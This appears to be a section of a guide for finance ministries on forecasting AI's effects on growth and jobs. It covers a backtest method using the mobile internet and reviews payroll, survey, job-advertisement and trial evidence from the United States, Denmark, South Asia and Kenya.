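If AI does 21 percent of the work, output can rise to at most 1.27 times today's level. At 90 percent the limit is 10 times, and at 99 percent it is 100 times. This is why economists can accept the same evidence about today's AI and still disagree widely about growth. Those who expect explosive growth think the share of work that needs people will shrink towards zero, including physical work. Others expect that some tasks, such as caring for patients or getting permission to build a power station, will still need people and will hold back everything else.

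Faster growth at the frontier could widen the relative productivity gap between poorer countries and the frontier, even as poorer countries grow faster than before. A country that stays 35 years behind has half the frontier's productivity if the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, but only a quarter if it grows by 4 percent.

A forecaster should present this kind of growth as a separate scenario, with its own probability and assumption about how long new ideas take to reach the country. Averaging it with the formula's result would hide the most important assumption, which is how much work will still need people.

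## Testing the forecast against AI's effects so far

A ministry can partly test its forecast without waiting ten years. It can use the same method to forecast the effects of an older technology, where the outcome is known, and compare its AI forecast with the effects economists have measured since 2022.

### Forecasting the mobile internet from 2005

Backtesting means cutting off the data at some past date, forecasting what came next and measuring the error. WIPO's pre-1990 equation leaves out 3G and 4G, so predicting them with it gives a rough backtest. The equation predicts an average lag of 13 years for 3G and 12 years for 4G, but the actual lags were 7 and 2 years.

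A stricter test would also drop information that nobody had at the time, because WIPO's records for older technologies run well past 2005. The mobile internet suits such a test. The first 3G networks opened in 2001, so a forecaster at the end of 2005 had records of landlines, mobile phones, computers and home internet but almost none of the mobile internet in poor countries. The test has four steps:

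1. Collect the figures as statistical offices had published them by the end of 2005, without later revisions.
2. Choose the comparison set and the complements in writing, using only evidence from before that date.
3. Forecast the share of people in each country who will use the mobile internet in 2015 and 2025, with a 95 percent range.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened, and with a simpler forecast based only on each country's income.

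The usual score is the average error, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. The figures below are invented.

| Country | Forecast and range | Forecast from income alone | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% (65 to 95) | 85% | 88% |
| Q | 55% (35 to 75) | 50% | 62% |
| R | 40% (20 to 60) | 30% | 35% |
| S | 35% (15 to 55) | 15% | 12% |

The method's average error is 10.75 percentage points, compared with 5.75 for the income forecast. The method did worse mainly because of country S, where many people owned basic phones but few could afford one that went online.

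The forecaster should decide before the test what counts as failure. A method fails if income alone predicts better, if many more than one in twenty countries fall outside its 95 percent ranges, or if it is consistently too optimistic about poor countries. The test should also measure the outcome being forecast. Even an accurate forecast of network coverage would have overestimated internet use, because so many people within range of a signal stay offline.

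Passing this test would be only modest evidence that the method works. One event, such as the arrival of cheap smartphones, could push the errors in a hundred countries the same way, so the test is closer to one trial than to a hundred. She should repeat it for mobile phones with a 1985 cutoff and for home internet with a 1993 cutoff. Hindsight is a problem here too, since everyone now knows that smartphones succeeded.

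### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a study first published in August 2025, uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

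Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

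Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. The losses are still small for a national forecast. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample and 57 percent of them were in the exposed groups, so an 11 percent fall amounts to at most 0.6 percent of all jobs.

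Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI caused the decline, and other economists have proposed other causes. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. In the payroll data, these jobs gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, so about 17 remain to be explained.

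Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18 points to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. If AI is good at the things colleges teach, the adjustment wrongly removes part of its effect. But the adjustment may also correctly remove an effect of the pandemic, if that left recent graduates less well prepared.

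The payroll sample may not represent the country either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. A forecaster can therefore trust the result for office industries more than the 19 percent figure for the whole country.

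### The same pattern in Denmark, with a different explanation

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on which workplaces had adopted AI, information the payroll data lack. Their late-2024 survey reached 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, software and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes among chatbot users with changes among similar non-users.

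By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the differences in earnings and hours were almost exactly zero, and the economists could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. But about 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupations, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings.

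Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces. Something other than AI may therefore have caused the decline in Denmark, and perhaps in the United States as well.

The Danish comparison can't entirely rule out an effect from AI, because it misses any effect that users and non-users share. An accounting firm without AI may lose clients to one that has it, or stop hiring trainees because it expects to buy AI next year. Comparisons between American towns had the same weakness when used to estimate the national effect of robots.

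### Job advertisements in 84 countries

*Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a paper presented at AMRO, a Singapore-based body that monitors East Asian economies, makes the broadest comparison. Its abstract describes an analysis of 555 million online job advertisements from 84 countries, from early 2021 to mid-2025. The paper compares the half of occupations that AI can more easily replace with the other half, before and after ChatGPT's release. In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by 5.8 percent relative to the rest. In other countries the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

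Finding a statistically significant effect in rich countries but not elsewhere doesn't establish that the two groups of countries differ. Suppose the effect is −5.8 percent in rich countries with a standard error of 2, and −1 percent elsewhere with a standard error of 3. Only the first is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them is 4.8 points with a standard error of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, so it could easily be chance. The World Bank also warns that its data are not fully representative of poorer countries, and online job advertisements miss most informal work.

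The differences between countries do suggest that AI contributed to the fall. Among countries with similar incomes, the fall was larger where people used AI more, had more schooling, spoke better English and sold more digital services abroad.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, are less optimistic about poor countries, though they measure exposure to AI rather than its effects. Few people there have jobs that AI could automate, but those who do are mostly clerks who are already online, so a lack of internet access would not delay the loss of their jobs. Many workers whom AI could help, however, are not online. In Mali, 12 percent of workers have jobs exposed to AI, but only a tenth of them are online, or 1.2 percent of all workers.

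Gmyrek and colleagues also compared what people do in the same occupation across 46 countries. Workers in developing countries do much less analytical work, so the usual exposure scores overstate what AI could do there. This could be another reason job advertisements have fallen less in poorer countries.

### Outsourced office work in South Asia

An average across poorer countries can hide losses in the industries that serve foreign customers. The World Bank studied job advertisements from about 196,000 South Asian firms. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by 1.6 percent for a typical difference in exposure to AI. The falls were larger at foreign multinationals' local offices and smaller at purely local firms. Monthly listings fell by about 20 percent in the most exposed white-collar occupations that AI can readily replace.

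Multinationals can move automated work between countries easily, so the World Bank's interpretation is plausible. Another possible explanation is that local firms adopted AI more slowly. In either case, a forecast based only on AI use inside the country would have missed part of the loss.

Firms can advertise fewer jobs without losing business. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) reports that South Asian industries exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships and becoming more integrated into global supply chains. Firms in these industries could be winning more foreign work while hiring fewer people to do it. Export earnings would show whether they are.

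### Business results in Kenya, and output elsewhere

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems in establishing cause, though it covers fewer people. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser. The researchers randomly chose which of 640 business owners would get the adviser and tracked revenues and profits over five months. Performance improved by just over 15 percent among strong performers and fell by about 8 percent among weak ones. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different advice to follow and carried it out differently.

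The average effect therefore depends on who uses the tool. If half the owners are strong performers, the average gain is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 8, or 3.5 percent. If only a quarter are, the average is a loss of about 2 percent. Current chatbots are much stronger than the one tested and may give fewer bad suggestions, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) still stressed users' judgement.

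Evidence on output elsewhere comes mostly from firms in rich countries. The World Bank cites a survey of 750 American finance chiefs that implies AI raised revenue per worker by 0.8 percentage points in high-skill services and finance in 2025. A study of 12,000 European firms found a 4 percent gain in labour productivity between 2019 and 2024. In China, the gains were larger at big firms and at already productive ones.

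Estimates for whole economies are weaker. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate from data on AI use that the labour time it saves is worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 percent of GDP. How much output rises depends on what people do with that time. In Denmark, 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, but their earnings did not rise.

### Why the results differ

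| Place | What researchers compared | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Denmark | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | December 2024 | Effects on earnings and hours above 2% ruled out |
| 42 high-income countries | Advertisements for jobs AI can and can't easily replace | Mid-2025 | Down 5.8% |
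| 42 other countries | The same | Mid-2025 | Small, could be chance |
| South Asia | Advertisements for more and less exposed jobs | 2025 | Down 1.6% on average, about 20% in the most replaceable jobs |
| Kenya | Business owners with and without an AI adviser | Before 2024 | Up 15% for strong performers, down 8% for weak ones |

The American and Danish results differ mainly because the economists asked different questions. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared occupations by exposure, they found the same pattern as the American studies. No American study in the table compares firms that use AI with firms that don't, because ADP removes the firms' identities.

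Labour law probably doesn't explain that contrast, since hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States. It could matter more in countries such as Germany, where factories adjusted to robots largely by hiring fewer young people. But American firms have also reduced hiring instead of dismissing staff, so a fall in hiring isn't by itself evidence of strong job protection.

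Interest rates began to rise in the United States eight months before ChatGPT's release, so they are an obvious possible cause of the American gap. The gap is 18 points after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss part of the effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and the study of 84 countries also adjusted for interest rates.

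Timing explains some of the difference. The American shortfall grew by four percentage points in the year to June 2026, a period that the Danish data don't cover. Economists could find out how much timing matters by ending the American data at December 2024 or extending the Danish data to 2026.

Differences in AI use fit the contrast between rich and poor countries best, but rich countries also have more office jobs, more remote work and better data. Within America, young workers' losses were largest in the states that use Claude most, where employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 19 percent, but those states may also differ in other ways.

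### Revising a forecast

A forecaster can combine new evidence with her forecast as she would combine a domestic study with a foreign one, by weighting each in inverse proportion to its squared error.

Suppose a ministry expected AI to reduce young people's employment in exposed jobs by 5 percent, with a typical error of 6 points. American estimates of the reduction range from about 6 to 19 percent, depending on the adjustments, so the ministry's forecaster uses 12 percent. She allows 5 points for uncertainty in the American figure and 10 for differences between countries, which combine to √(5² + 10²), or 11.2. The weight on the American evidence is therefore 36 ÷ (36 + 125), or 22 percent, and this raises her forecast from 5 to 6.6 percent.

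A ministry that took the 19 percent at face value, with a typical error of 3 points, would give it a weight of 80 percent and raise its forecast to 16.2 percent. That forecast would be mistaken because it leaves out the differences between countries.

Evidence from the home country counts for much more. If a national survey then finds a loss of 2 percent with a typical error of 4 points, the forecast falls from 6.6 to 3.7 percent. Updates of one study should not count as separate evidence. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the American payroll study cover many of the same workers, so the later version should replace the earlier one.

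Some findings are reasons to revise an input to the forecast rather than the final number. A survey of tasks might show that office workers in country B, from the earlier example, do less analytical work than the standard scores imply. If this lowers B's exposure from 0.15 to 0.12, its forecast productivity gain falls from 1.1 to 0.9 percent.

### What to watch first

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs vary widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3 percent a year since November 2022. To reach half its November 2022 level by mid-2030, it would have to fall by about 14 percent a year from now on.

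At the other extreme, Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will raise American GDP by about 1 percent over ten years. One study that the World Bank cites attributes to AI a 2.2 percent rise in American labour productivity in 2026, relative to a forecast from January 2020. If even half of that rise is due to AI, the gain already matches what Acemoglu's estimate implies for the full ten years. But the pandemic makes any comparison with that forecast doubtful.

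How soon an indicator can separate two forecasts depends on how far apart they are and how much the indicator varies by chance:

periods needed ≈ (2 × chance variation in one period ÷ difference between the forecasts)²

If two forecasts of productivity growth differ by 0.5 percentage points a year, and growth varies by about 1 point a year for other reasons, it takes 16 years to tell them apart. If two forecasts of the hiring gap for young workers differ by 10 points, and a monthly survey measures that gap with an error of 10 points, it takes four months. These estimates assume that errors in different periods are unrelated, so in practice both would take longer.

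| Indicator | How often | If AI replaces workers quickly | If AI spreads like earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs | Monthly | The gap widens and appears in more countries | The gap levels off |
| Job advertisements at multinationals' offices in South Asia | Monthly | They keep falling, and local suppliers follow | They settle at a lower level |
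| Export earnings from office services | Quarterly | They fall as customers use AI instead | They keep growing, with fewer new hires |
| Share of working hours spent using AI | Once or twice a year | It rises fast in exposed jobs | It rises by a few points a year |
| Hiring at firms that use AI, compared with similar firms that don't | Yearly | AI users cut hiring first | The two groups stay close |

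The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks the first of these for the United States every month. A finance ministry could build its own version from tax or social security records, which in many countries cover all registered employees. The last indicator takes longer to collect because it requires asking firms about AI and linking their answers to those records, as Statistics Denmark did. It is also the best check on whether a widening gap in the first indicator is related to AI.
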